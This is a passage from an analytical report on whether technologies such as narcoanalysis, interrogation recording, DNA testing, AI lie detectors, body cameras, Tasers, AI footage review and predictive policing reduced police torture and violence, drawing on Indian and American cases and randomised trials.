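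The tests were also far too few to replace coercive interrogation, which was an everyday practice. The India Forum reports that one laboratory in Ahmedabad tested over 11,500 suspects between 1973 and 2014, or about 280 a year. Police in small towns had no laboratory to turn to when they wanted a quick answer about a theft.

Judges nevertheless accepted the argument. High Courts that upheld the tests between 2004 and 2008 also held that police did not need consent because the tests were a natural part of an investigation, and that the good of society required them, according to Lokaneeta's article *Truth telling* (Canada Watch, 2012). Project 39A's *Bitter truths* adds that the home ministry ignored its own scientific committee, which had advised against using brain scans as evidence until they had been validated in India.

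The Supreme Court banned compulsory testing in *Selvi* in May 2010, holding that it violates the constitutional rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. The judges also barred the results of voluntary tests as evidence, because a drugged person does not control what he says. But they still allowed voluntary tests, under safeguards, and they let prosecutors use anything that police discover with the help of one, under the same section 27. Police therefore still had a good reason to persuade suspects to consent.

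Consent means little in police custody. Arun Ferreira, the former detainee whose account of unmarked abuse Lokaneeta cites, described a fabricated letter of consent in Mumbai and a court order dictating his consent in Bangalore. This happened before *Selvi*, but disregard for consent continued after the ruling. After a rape case in Hathras in 2020, the Uttar Pradesh government announced narcoanalysis for the victim's family as well as the accused. In 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a Patna High Court order accepting a police plan to test every accused person in a case.

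### What Lokaneeta found

Lokaneeta interviewed police officers, forensic psychologists and lawyers, mostly between 2013 and 2016. She found that police use of the tests was much less orderly than the planned shift away from torture that the government claimed. One psychologist recalled that police calmed a crowd angry about an unsolved crime by announcing that the suspect would have a scientific test. Others said that police came to them when they had no evidence or too many suspects, and sometimes only to gain time. A retired officer had given a suspect beer mixed with brandy, filmed him talking and called this the equivalent of narcoanalysis. Alcohol may have replaced beatings for suspects like this one.

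The worst abuse Lokaneeta describes followed the Mumbai train bombings of July 2006, which killed 189 people. Police charged thirteen men. According to Lokaneeta, all of them were reportedly tortured and twelve confessed. They testified to electric shocks and beatings on the soles of their feet with a flour mill belt. Police also took them to Bangalore for narcoanalysis. One man said that the psychologist there slapped him and squeezed his ear with pliers during the test. He said she asked him what comes after six, and he answered "seven". In the recording he later saw, "seven" was his answer to a question about how many bombs the group had made.

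These accounts come from defendants with an obvious motive to discredit their confessions. The trial judge did not believe them, citing thin medical evidence and the men's failure to complain to magistrates, and he convicted twelve of them in 2015. But the men said that police had threatened them before each hearing and that doctors rarely examined them, which would explain both the lack of complaints and the thin medical evidence. In July 2025 the Bombay High Court overturned all twelve convictions and found the confessions unreliable. The state appealed, and the Supreme Court ordered that the ruling not serve as precedent in the meantime, but it did not send the men back to prison.

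Lokaneeta concludes that the tests failed to replace torture because they had the same aim. Interrogators still wanted the suspect to produce the truth himself, and they still acted on his body to get it, using a drug or electrodes instead of a belt. If he did not say what they expected, they had the same reason to hurt him as before. Massoud (2022), another reviewer of the book, describes in *Truth Machines* officials moving torture from police interrogation rooms to a new setting, which this report calls relocation.

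The argument explains the Mumbai case well, but it goes too far if it means that no test could ever spare anyone. Police could use a test to rule people out. Forensic psychologists told Lokaneeta that their work protects the innocent, and the Mumbai defendant Abdul Wahid Shaikh at first felt relieved to see someone in a laboratory coat, because he expected the test to clear him. But a test can clear a suspect only if the police are willing to believe a result that leaves them without a culprit, and in a case with 189 dead they were under great pressure not to. They might be more willing in a burglary case, but nobody has sampled ordinary cases to find out.

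Miles (2020), in *Coercive police interrogation in India*, cites a remark in Lokaneeta's book that police used narcoanalysis mainly for "economic offenses", such as fraud, but notes that her detailed cases do not reflect this. If the remark is right, most of the tests went to people whom police were unlikely to beat anyway, while poor suspects in theft and murder cases continued to face the old methods. The tests would then have replaced almost no beatings, even if police never beat anyone they tested. The terrorism cases also suggest little replacement, since those suspects faced both the tests and the old methods.

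Deaths in custody do not show a decline either. An Asian Centre for Human Rights report cited in *Truth telling* counted 16,836 deaths between 1994 and 2008, or about 1,200 a year, while the tests were spreading. That total includes prisons, where many deaths have natural causes. For police custody alone, the government told parliament that the National Human Rights Commission had registered 146, 136, 112, 100 and 175 deaths in the five years to March 2022. The low of 100 came in the first year of the pandemic, so the fall before it and the jump after it may have little to do with how police behave. These numbers are too crude to detect a modest change, since most torture does not kill, but they do not support the idea that torture was declining.

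### Torture that leaves no marks

A government can also appear to have replaced torture when police have only changed their methods. The political scientist Darius Rejali argued in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that public monitoring has this effect. When journalists, judges or human rights groups are likely to see a prisoner's body, torturers who want to continue choose methods that cause severe pain but leave few visible marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing, sleep deprivation or choking with water.

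Rejali's evidence is a history of techniques across many countries over roughly a century. He found that British, French and American police and soldiers, including those in the colonies, were often early users of such methods. This makes sense if democracies were the ones under scrutiny. Authoritarian governments adopted the methods widely from about the 1960s, as international human rights monitoring grew.

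The historian Alfred McCoy offers a competing explanation in *A Question of Torture* (2006), which traces modern psychological torture to research that the CIA funded during the Cold War and then taught to its allies. Rejali replies that many of the techniques are older than the CIA. That answers the question of their origin, but CIA training could still partly explain their spread.

The harder problem for Rejali is that unmarked torture usually enters the record only if somebody asks the victim, whereas a beating that leaves scars may come to light years later. Police in an unmonitored dictatorship could have used electric shocks for decades without anyone writing it down. Some of the link between monitoring and clean methods may therefore come from monitors discovering methods that were already in use.

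American history partly supports him. History News Network describes police turning to force that left fewer marks after *Brown v. Mississippi* in 1936, and calls this the third degree. But the Wickersham investigators had documented the third degree under that name five years earlier, so the ruling cannot have created it. Newspapers were already attacking the police by then, and that may have been enough monitoring to prompt the change.

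Monitoring is still worth doing because it may prevent some torture, even as it changes the form of the rest. But we should be suspicious when officials offer a drug injected in a hospital by someone in a white coat as proof that torture has ended, because an injection also leaves almost no visible trace.

### Recording the interrogation

A complete recording avoids part of this problem, because a viewer can see forced standing or hear a threat. Recording is also a more direct remedy than a lie detector, because it makes abuse riskier for officers without giving them a new way to get a confession. Leo puts it first among his reforms. By 2014, twenty American states and the District of Columbia required police to record interrogations in at least some serious cases.

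Police officers do seem to behave differently when they know they are being recorded. In an experiment that Saul Kassin and colleagues reported in 2014, 61 police investigators questioned people about a mock theft. The researchers told only half the investigators that they were being recorded. Those investigators made less use of tactics that play down the seriousness of a confession, and their suspects felt that they pushed less hard. But the investigators had no real crime to solve, and the experiment provides little evidence about what officers might do before they turn the camera on.

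Abuse can move into that gap. The man in the Mumbai case who described the pliers also said that his interrogators beat him before asking him to speak to the camera. China began requiring recordings in the most serious cases in 2013, but Human Rights Watch (2015) found in *Tiger Chairs and Cell Bosses* that police would torture a suspect and then film the confession. Such a recording is worse than none, because it shows a calm man admitting to a crime and leads a judge to think he was not abused.

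Whether recording replaces abuse therefore depends on when it starts and what happens if some of it is missing. If police have to record only the final statement, they can still abuse a suspect during the hours or days before it. They have less reason to do so if they must record the whole time in custody and courts presume that a confession is inadmissible when there is an unexplained gap before it. Several American states have such a presumption, although it usually covers only the questioning itself.

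India's Supreme Court ordered cameras in every police station in December 2020. In September 2025 it opened a case on its own initiative about missing and broken cameras, after a newspaper reported eleven deaths in police custody in Rajasthan in about eight months. Because police control the equipment, a camera failure at a crucial moment may or may not be accidental. The same question arises with police body cameras.

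### DNA and the value of a confession

DNA testing ought to weaken the motive for coercion more than any polygraph could. It can identify a culprit who says nothing, and it can clear a suspect detectives believe is guilty. If interrogators want to solve a case, a laboratory result should be as useful to them as a confession.

The 1997 murder of Michelle Moore-Bosko in Norfolk, Virginia, shows how forensic science can fail to replace coercive interrogation. Detectives questioned her neighbour Danial Williams for more than eleven hours. They gave him a polygraph test, lied to him about the result and threatened him with a capital charge, and he confessed. Months later, tests showed that his DNA did not match the evidence from the scene. The detectives still believed his confession and decided that he must have had accomplices. They got false confessions from three more men, whose DNA did not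 match either. The DNA belonged to Omar Ballard, who admitted the crime after a brief interrogation and had acted alone. Courts still convicted all four innocent men.

A confession can shape how people interpret everything else in a case. According to Leo, once a suspect confesses, police tend to stop investigating, prosecutors bring more serious charges, defence lawyers press for a guilty plea, and juries convict even when other evidence contradicts the confession. False confessions convince people partly because they contain details that only the culprit should know, which detectives have usually let slip during questioning.

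Nobody seems to have measured whether police rely less on confessions now than before DNA testing, and there are reasons to doubt that any effect is large. Most crimes leave no useful biological evidence, and even when one does, a detective may still want a confession to show intent or to explain why the DNA was there.

DNA testing has helped most clearly by exposing the harm done by the methods that replaced the third degree. Leo reported in 2017 that about 15% of the more than 350 people exonerated by DNA in the United States had falsely confessed. The Innocence Project, which keeps the count, has since put the share at about 29%, probably because of differences over what counts as a false confession. The share was about 13% in the larger National Registry of Exonerations, which includes cases without DNA. Exonerated people are not a random sample of prisoners, so these figures cannot show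 how often interrogation produces false confessions, but the cases do prove that people confess to murders they did not commit even when nobody hits them.

Psychological interrogation largely replaced the third degree in the United States, and very few suspects would want that reversed. But an innocent man can still lose decades of his life to a psychological interrogation, and a jury is less likely to suspect that something was wrong than if he had come to court with a broken nose.

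### AI lie detection

Companies and researchers now offer AI systems that look for deception in eye movements, faces, voices or the words people use. They usually propose these systems as replacements for the polygraph or an interviewer's hunches, and few promise to end beatings. Polygraphs and hunches are milder than beatings, so replacing them offers a smaller possible gain.

The best-known European attempt was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that ended in 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software scored their faces for signs of lying. Its developers reported about 75% accuracy in an early test on 32 people, some of whom were acting out lies and had no reason to be afraid. Converus, an American company, sells EyeDetect, which tracks a person's eyes and pupils while they answer questions on a screen. The company claims accuracy of between 86%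 and 90%, based mostly on studies by researchers connected with it. Police forces and employers in dozens of countries have used EyeDetect, mainly to screen staff and job applicants.

Accuracy tends to drop when the material changes. Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on true and false statements, and it classified roughly 80% of new statements of the same kinds correctly. On a kind of statement it had not trained on, its accuracy was about the same as chance. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) used general-purpose AI to judge recordings of people in 12 experiments. With short interrogations, it judged most people to be lying, so it correctly identified 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truthful statements. Its average accuracy was about 53%, little better than the human figure.

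Stronger models will probably do better on tests like these. Training or grading a system on real interrogations is harder, because someone has to know who was lying, and the exonerations show that neither a confession nor a conviction proves it. When few people lie, even a good system can flag far more honest people than liars. If 10 travellers in 10,000 are lying and the software is right 80% of the time, it flags 8 liars and 1,998 honest people.

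Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) found a different risk in an experiment with a text-based detector that was right about two-thirds of the time. Without it, people accused others of lying only about a fifth of the time, perhaps because a false accusation is socially awkward. Those who chose to see the algorithm's result made far more accusations. Interrogators don't share this reluctance, but a border officer or a manager might, and a cheap detector could lead them to accuse people they would otherwise have left alone.

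The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies lie detectors for police and border control as high-risk. Their makers must test and document them, but the Act does not ban them. A police force that buys one could still use it as Keeler used his polygraph, by telling a suspect that the computer has detected a lie.

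## Did body cameras and Tasers reduce police violence?

Police forces buy body cameras and Tasers on the promise that officers will hurt and kill fewer people. A camera, like recording an interrogation, makes abuse riskier for officers but gives them no new options. A Taser, which fires two wired darts and disables a person with an electric shock, doesn't change that risk, but it gives officers an alternative when they might otherwise fire a gun. So the test of a camera is whether officers use less force while wearing one, and the main test of a Taser is whether officers who carry one fire their guns less often. Axon, formerly Taser International, sells both devices.

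### The Rialto trial

In 2012 Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland began what was probably the first randomised trial of body cameras, in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people with 54 frontline officers. They randomly assigned shifts rather than officers, because splitting the officers would have left two tiny groups and officers worked in pairs. Over a year, officers wore cameras on about half of 988 shifts. According to Crime in America, a blog that summarises the study, there were 17 incidents of force on the shifts without cameras and 8 on the shifts with them. Complaints against officers fell by about 90% compared with the year before.

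The trial was small but influential. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Big test of police body cams defies expectations*, Axon cited it on its website, and a federal judge cited it in 2013 when she ordered New York's police to try cameras for a year. In 2014 a white officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, and protesters across the country demanded more accountable policing. According to *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), civil rights groups backed cameras, with conditions, and the Justice Department put up $20 million for them in 2015.

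The evidence was thin for so much spending. If cameras made no difference, and each of the 25 incidents was equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would still occur about one time in nine. The researchers' statistical model did find the difference in force significant. But according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database that rates programmes, complaints did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras. The 90% fall in complaints comes only from the comparison with the previous year.

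Motherboard pointed out that force also fell on both kinds of shift, with and without cameras. The same officers worked both, so they may have carried habits from one to the other, and the trial would then understate the cameras' effect. However, Farrar, an author of the study, was also Rialto's police chief, and anything else he changed that year could have reduced force on every shift.

### Larger trials

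Ariel's team then ran ten trials at eight police forces in Britain and the United States, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, which combines the results, found no average effect on police use of force. It estimated a rise of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) from −0.09 to 0.13. Use of force fell at some sites and rose at others.

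According to CrimeSolutions, officers were assaulted 14% more often per arrest on the shifts with cameras. Ariel's team suspected that self-conscious officers hesitate and lose control of a confrontation. Another possible explanation is that officers, who report these assaults themselves, are more willing to report a shove when they have a recording.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, describes the largest single trial, in which police in Washington, DC, randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Over at least seven months, the officers with cameras used force slightly more, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year. The standard error was 87, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Officers with cameras also received slightly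 more complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant. The effects were small and insignificant in all seven police districts.

Force did not fall across the whole department after the cameras arrived, as it should have if they had restrained officers with and without cameras alike. Such a spillover could have hidden a real effect, since about a third of calls drew a mix of both groups. Yokum and colleagues also found no effect at night, when fewer phones and street cameras are around, which is evidence against the idea that those were already restraining officers. Officers may have stopped noticing their body cameras.

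Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies of body cameras in a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. On average, cameras reduced force by 6.8%, with an interval from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, reviewed American attempts of every kind to reduce police force, including training and federal oversight. Across 18 studies of 27 interventions, force fell by 11% on average, with an interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise. Ten of the studies concerned cameras. They calculated that a new study of the same sort might find anything from a 35% fall to a 22% rise.

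A halving of force, as in Rialto, is therefore far from typical. But none of these figures measures abuse, because the trials count lawful and unlawful force together, while the substitution argument concerns only unlawful force. If 1 in 20 recorded uses of force were excessive and cameras prevented half of those, total force would fall by 2.5%, which even 30 studies together could not distinguish from no change. Cameras might also make officers report force that they used to leave out, which would hide a fall in actual force. Yokum and colleagues thought it implausible that cameras would have a large effect on unreported force and almost none on reported force, which seems right. Cameras could still have modestly reduced the worst conduct, but nobody has shown that they did.

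### Who controls the recording

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) examined whether officers had followed the rules, to find out why the ten trials disagreed. On shifts with cameras, officers had to record every encounter from the moment they left the car and tell people they were being recorded. On the other shifts, they were not to use cameras at all. Data from the cameras showed who had complied.

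| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on the others | 3 | 71% higher |
| Ignored the protocol on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

The last four sites unsurprisingly showed no difference, since their two kinds of shift were much the same in practice. The 71% rise is harder to explain, but a suspect may see a camera switched on halfway through an argument as the start of an arrest and react accordingly. Ariel and colleagues recommend that officers switch on the camera and announce it early in an encounter.

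This finding has influenced camera policy more than the evidence justifies. The researchers randomly assigned shifts, but not which sites followed the protocol. Where officers follow instructions about cameras, they probably also follow instructions about violence, and they may respond to being recorded differently from officers in a less disciplined force. The two key groups also had only three sites each. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce the use of force more where officers have little discretion over recording, but they called for more research before anyone relies on this result.

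Strict recording rules may be necessary for body cameras to reduce police violence, but they were not enough in Washington. Officers there had to start recording as soon as they got a call. On 98% of days in 2016, the department had at least one video per call attended by an officer with a camera, but use of force did not fall.

Officers' motivation may explain some of the difference. Jefferys and colleagues found that force and complaints fell by 31% in two camera trials whose officers had volunteered, compared with about 8% in studies of compulsory reforms, though the gap was not statistically significant. The volunteers may have taken the recording rules more seriously. In the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues found that cameras calmed confrontations, with stronger effects in incidents that looked less serious at the start. The effect also varied with rank,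 which they link to junior officers' career worries. This fits the officer's calculation described earlier, since a recording is a bigger threat to someone who still hopes for promotion.

A camera can also fail to record without anyone breaking a rule. ABC15's *Officers’ body cameras all fell off during violent arrest* (2026) describes an arrest in Phoenix in late 2024 in which the cameras of all three main officers came off before police repeatedly punched and kneed the man. The department told reporters that it did not track how often this happens and did not think it was a concern. Cameras will sometimes come off in a struggle, but a force that doesn't count these cases cannot know whether they happen more often to some officers than to others. The same is true of unexplained gaps in recorded interrogations.

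### Why complaints fell when force did not

The only significant effect the Campbell review found was a 16.6% fall in complaints, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 30.0%. CrimeSolutions describes a trial in which complaints fell while recorded force rose. Lum and colleagues could not say whether complaints fell because officers were behaving better or because people were reporting less.

Cameras could improve officers' behaviour without reducing their use of force. Many complaints are about rudeness, and it is easier for an officer to stop swearing than to change how he makes a difficult arrest. But officers in surveys tend to like cameras because they expect the footage to protect them from false accusations. Cameras may deter people from making exaggerated complaints. They may also deter people with genuine grievances who fear that the police will use the video against them, or who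 cannot remember exactly what happened and know that the officer can check the footage.

These explanations predict different things. If officers behave better, the number of complaints that investigators uphold should fall. If cameras mainly deter false complaints, upheld complaints should stay about the same in number but make up a larger share of the total. If cameras intimidate people with valid complaints into not filing them, upheld complaints will also fall, but confidential surveys of people whom the police have stopped would show no improvement. Most trials have counted complaints without collecting the evidence needed to distinguish between these explanations.

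In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found that complaints almost disappeared at the forces in their trials, on shifts with and without cameras alike. They favour better behaviour as the explanation, with officers carrying good habits from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. The data fit this theory, but anything else that changed at those forces during the trials could also explain the drop. In Washington, complaints did not fall among officers with or without cameras, so the effect is not automatic.

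### AI review of the footage

A recording deters an officer only if he thinks somebody may watch it. Studies suggest that police, prosecutors, journalists and everyone else together review 5% or less of body camera footage, according to *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025). Phoenix officers uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020, and watching it all would take about 240 people working full-time for a year. Several companies now sell software that analyses all of a department's footage.

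Reviewing all the footage could do a lot to deter an officer from hitting someone. His risk of punishment is the share of footage that anyone reviews multiplied by the share of visible abuse that supervisors punish. With invented figures of 5% for both shares, the risk is 0.25%, just below the 0.3% at which the officer in the earlier example stopped beating people. If software reviews all the footage and supervisors still punish 5% of the abuse, the risk rises to 5% and he stops. But if supervisors get so many alerts that they act on only 1 in 400, the risk falls back to 0.25%, and the department's spending on the software hasn't deterred him.

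Researchers have mostly studied Truleo, an American product that transcribes body-camera audio and labels what officers say. As Watts and colleagues explain, it rates an encounter as highly professional if the officer uses at least 25 words before taking official action, uses no impolite language, and neither threatens nor uses force. An encounter can be rated substandard if a supervisor confirms that the officer was impolite and that this broke the department's standards. The supervisor's check protects officers from the software's mistakes, but the rating still depends mainly on manners. An officer who calmly used too much force would not get the top rating, but would not necessarily get the bottom one.

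The trials so far show modest improvements:

- *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials at two large American agencies. In the one that was operating under a consent decree, a reform agreement enforced by a court, substandard encounters fell significantly. In the other, which had no outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more common.
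- *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports six-month trials in two small Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers whose footage went through Truleo's review had more highly professional encounters, but the difference was not significant. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction. The result for the two departments together weakened once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

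The Apache Junction trial involved only 35 officers, so its fall in police use of force deserves about as much caution as Rialto's. It would be a mistake to base another national programme on it before there are results from larger trials.

Evidence that anyone is disciplined or retrained because of an AI review is much harder to find. The Arizona researchers' outcomes include professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations, but not what a sergeant did about a bad encounter. The feature that Watts and colleagues studied automatically emails praise to officers after a highly professional encounter. Officers in Casa Grande, where the feature was on, thought Truleo more appropriate for their work than officers in Apache Junction, where it was off. Praise may improve behaviour, and it makes the software easier to introduce, but it does not make officers more likely to be punished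 for abuse.

Police resistance also limits what the software can do. Unions in Seattle and Vallejo, California, pushed to stop its adoption. In Aurora, Colorado, 220 officers used 57% less profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language over six months of AI review, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The department had stopped using the software by the time the researchers reported this. Police chiefs can cancel the software, and officers who expect that have less reason to change.

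Police departments cannot as easily cancel oversight by courts and outside researchers. In 2013, a federal court found the New York Police Department's street stops unconstitutional, and in 2021 it approved an AI study of the department's footage. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise from an officer's words when an encounter had become a stop that legally requires reasonable suspicion. They concluded that running the models on more footage would probably uncover large numbers of stops that officers never reported. In searches that supposedly had the person's consent, officers used the word "search" only about 46% of the time, and used all three elements of the wording in the department's guide 3.2% of the time.

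So the cameras had recorded misconduct that was missing from the paperwork, and nobody had looked for it on any scale. Here AI review does more to find abuse that no longer appears in the official figures than to deter it. The models pick out footage for people to check, but they cannot settle whether a particular stop was lawful. Who is allowed to check the footage matters more than the software, which is why *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, argues that the public should own the footage and that claims about such products should be tested independently.

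### Tasers in Chicago

Tasers have had fewer good trials than cameras. The most informative study comes from Chicago, where the police bought Tasers in 2004 but gave them only to sergeants and field training officers. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) compared the change in use of force among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had carried Tasers all along. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' use of force by the same amount, such as a rise in crime.

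Before 2010, patrol officers sometimes had to call a sergeant to bring a Taser, so the new policy changed the sergeants' work too. To account for this, Ba and Grogger counted only incidents that sergeants had handled without patrol officers. The table shows average monthly incidents per 100 officers.

| | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
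|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' total use of force rose by 0.53 incidents, while the sergeants' rose by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is the estimated effect of the Tasers, an increase of just over 10% that was borderline statistically significant. Taser incidents rose by about 0.52 and other kinds of force fell by about 0.23, so more than half of the new Taser use added to other force instead of replacing it. Some of it may have replaced rough handling that officers did not have to report. Even so, this looks like net-widening, in which officers used Tasers on people they would once have talked into handcuffs. Most of the decline was in force milder than a gun,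 a punch or a baton.

In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and made officers qualify again. By then the manufacturer had added heart and breathing risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force to its training. Patrol officers' Taser use halved. Ba and Grogger estimate that in this later period Tasers replaced other force of almost every kind, including punches and batons, and that total force was about 14% lower than it would have been.

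The estimated 14% fall is encouraging but uncertain, because it depends on a comparison with sergeants. Patrol officers' total use of force was almost the same after the retraining as before 2010, at 2.63 against 2.59. Force by sergeants rose by 0.41 over the same years, and the method assumes that patrol officers' force would otherwise have risen by the same amount. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2010, which supports the assumption, but something that affected only sergeants after 2012 would produce the same result. The study also can't show that better training made the difference, because sergeants took the new course too, so there was no untrained group to compare with.

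Ba and Grogger found no significant effect on firearm use in either period. In the later period, the best estimate was a fall of 0.016 incidents, or about 3 fewer gun incidents for every 100 extra Taser incidents. If a gun incident did as much harm as 50 Taser incidents, the break-even rate would be 2 per 100, so at that estimate Tasers would reduce total harm even without counting the punches they replaced. But the data are consistent with anything from a fall of more than four-fifths in gun use to a rise of about a fifth, and in the first period the best estimate was an increase. Chicago recorded 733 firearm incidents in eleven years, far more than earlier studies had, but still too few to settle the question.

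Injuries to police fell, but injuries to civilians did not. Officers were injured in 16.5% of incidents involving Tasers, compared with 26.0% of those involving intermediate force such as pepper spray and 53.6% of those involving major force such as punches. Civilians were injured in 36.9%, 22.3% and 41.0% of these incidents, respectively. Using a Taser instead of punches therefore lowers the risk of injury for both sides, but using one instead of pepper spray lowers the officer's risk and raises the civilian's. The records did not show how serious the injuries were, and the pain of the shock did not count as an injury. Most of the measurable benefit went to the police, which helps explain why officers adopted Tasers so readily.

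### Do Tasers replace guns?

Many other studies find that Tasers reduce injuries, to suspects as well as officers. Most compare injury rates in incidents where police used a Taser with rates in incidents where they used something else. That comparison misses the scale effect, which is that officers who carry Tasers may use force on more people. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007. Force also rose sharply in Orlando after the police there got Tasers, though it fell in Austin. These are simple before-and-after counts, and a rise in crime could explain either increase.

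The evidence on whether Tasers reduce police gun use is mixed. In a training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, researchers put 64 officers through simulated confrontations and gave Tasers to half of them. When the simulated suspect became potentially lethal, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 who had them. The effect is large, but the officers knew they could not be killed if the Taser failed.

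The best evidence that Tasers prevent real shootings comes from what happened after a 2016 federal appeals court ruling, which barred officers from using them on people who merely resisted arrest and posed no immediate danger. Jefferys and colleagues cite a study that found police in the states covered by the ruling then shot 2.9 more people a month. The study uses real shootings, so it avoids the artificial setting of the training exercise, but other events in those states could have contributed to the increase.

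This result and Chicago's could both be right. Officers who have relied on Tasers for years may have lost the habit of wrestling or waiting, so taking Tasers away could lead to shootings that would not have happened if the officers had never had them. In that case, withdrawing Tasers would be dangerous even though introducing them had not reduced shootings. A police chief deciding whether to buy Tasers may therefore need different evidence from one deciding whether to restrict them.

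Chicago's rules suggest why Tasers may replace guns only to a limited extent. Officers could use a Taser on anyone actively resisting arrest, but a firearm only against someone likely to cause death or serious injury. In most cases where an officer could use a Taser, he therefore could not lawfully have fired a gun. Where he could have, he may not want to trust his life to a Taser, especially if the other person has a gun. The most promising cases for replacement are in between, such as a man with a knife standing some distance away.

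In 2022 Axon announced that it aimed to halve gun deaths between American police and the public within ten years, and it followed this with a longer-range Taser. The early figures show no sign of progress. According to Jefferys and colleagues, police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, more than 1,160 of them (97%) with firearms. The tally they use, by the campaign group Mapping Police Violence, has exceeded 1,000 every year since 2013.

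Killings by police stayed high while both devices spread. By 2016, 80% of the largest American police agencies had adopted cameras, and about 15,000 agencies already had Tasers. But we can't tell from the national trend whether either device works. Gun sales and murders rose sharply in 2020, and police might have killed even more people without cameras and Tasers. If killings fall by 2032, it will also be hard for Axon to claim credit, unless shootings fall faster in places that adopt its new Taser than in similar places that don't.

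## Do predictive policing and face recognition replace indiscriminate stops?

Police buy predictive software and face recognition to decide whom to confront, whereas body cameras and Tasers matter only once an officer has confronted someone. Supporters argue that officers who know where a burglary is likely, or what a wanted man looks like, have less reason to stop passers-by on a hunch.

The designers of LASER, a Los Angeles policing programme, compared it to laser surgery, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). They promised it would remove violent offenders with "minimal invasiveness and minimal harm to the people and areas around them", and without task forces or saturation patrols.

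Suppose a force makes 1,000 stops a year and 1 in 10 catches an offender, so 900 of the people stopped are innocent. Software then raises the success rate to 1 in 2. If the force only wants to catch the same 100 offenders, it can make 200 stops, 100 of them of innocent people. If it keeps its officers as busy as before, it still makes 1,000 stops, 500 of them of innocent people. If stops become so easy to justify that the force makes more than 1,800, it will stop more innocent people than it did without the software. Better information therefore reduces the number of innocent people stopped only if commanders don't use it to make many more stops.

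Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crimes to choose small areas for extra patrols. Person-based prediction scores individuals on their chance of committing or suffering violence, much as courts score defendants before trial. Face recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for stored faces. In live use, the software compares every passer-by on camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when the similarity passes a threshold. After a crime, a detective can submit a still from security footage and get back the most similar faces from a database such as police mugshots.

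### Predicting places in Los Angeles

The best-known place-based product, PredPol, grew out of mathematics for earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided the city into boxes 150 metres square and estimated the rate of crime in each box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μₙ is the box's usual crime rate, estimated from the past year, and the sum covers each earlier crime in the box, which happened at time tᵢ. Every crime temporarily raises the expected rate, because burglars and car thieves often return to a street where they have succeeded. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

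The researchers tested the formula in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers got. The maps looked alike, so officers did not know whether the software or the analyst had drawn them. Over 510 days, 4.2% of the targeted crimes happened inside the software's boxes on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes.

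Mohler and colleagues also estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer burglaries and car crimes per division each week, a fall of 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. However, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data were too imprecise to show that the software had prevented more crime than the analysts.

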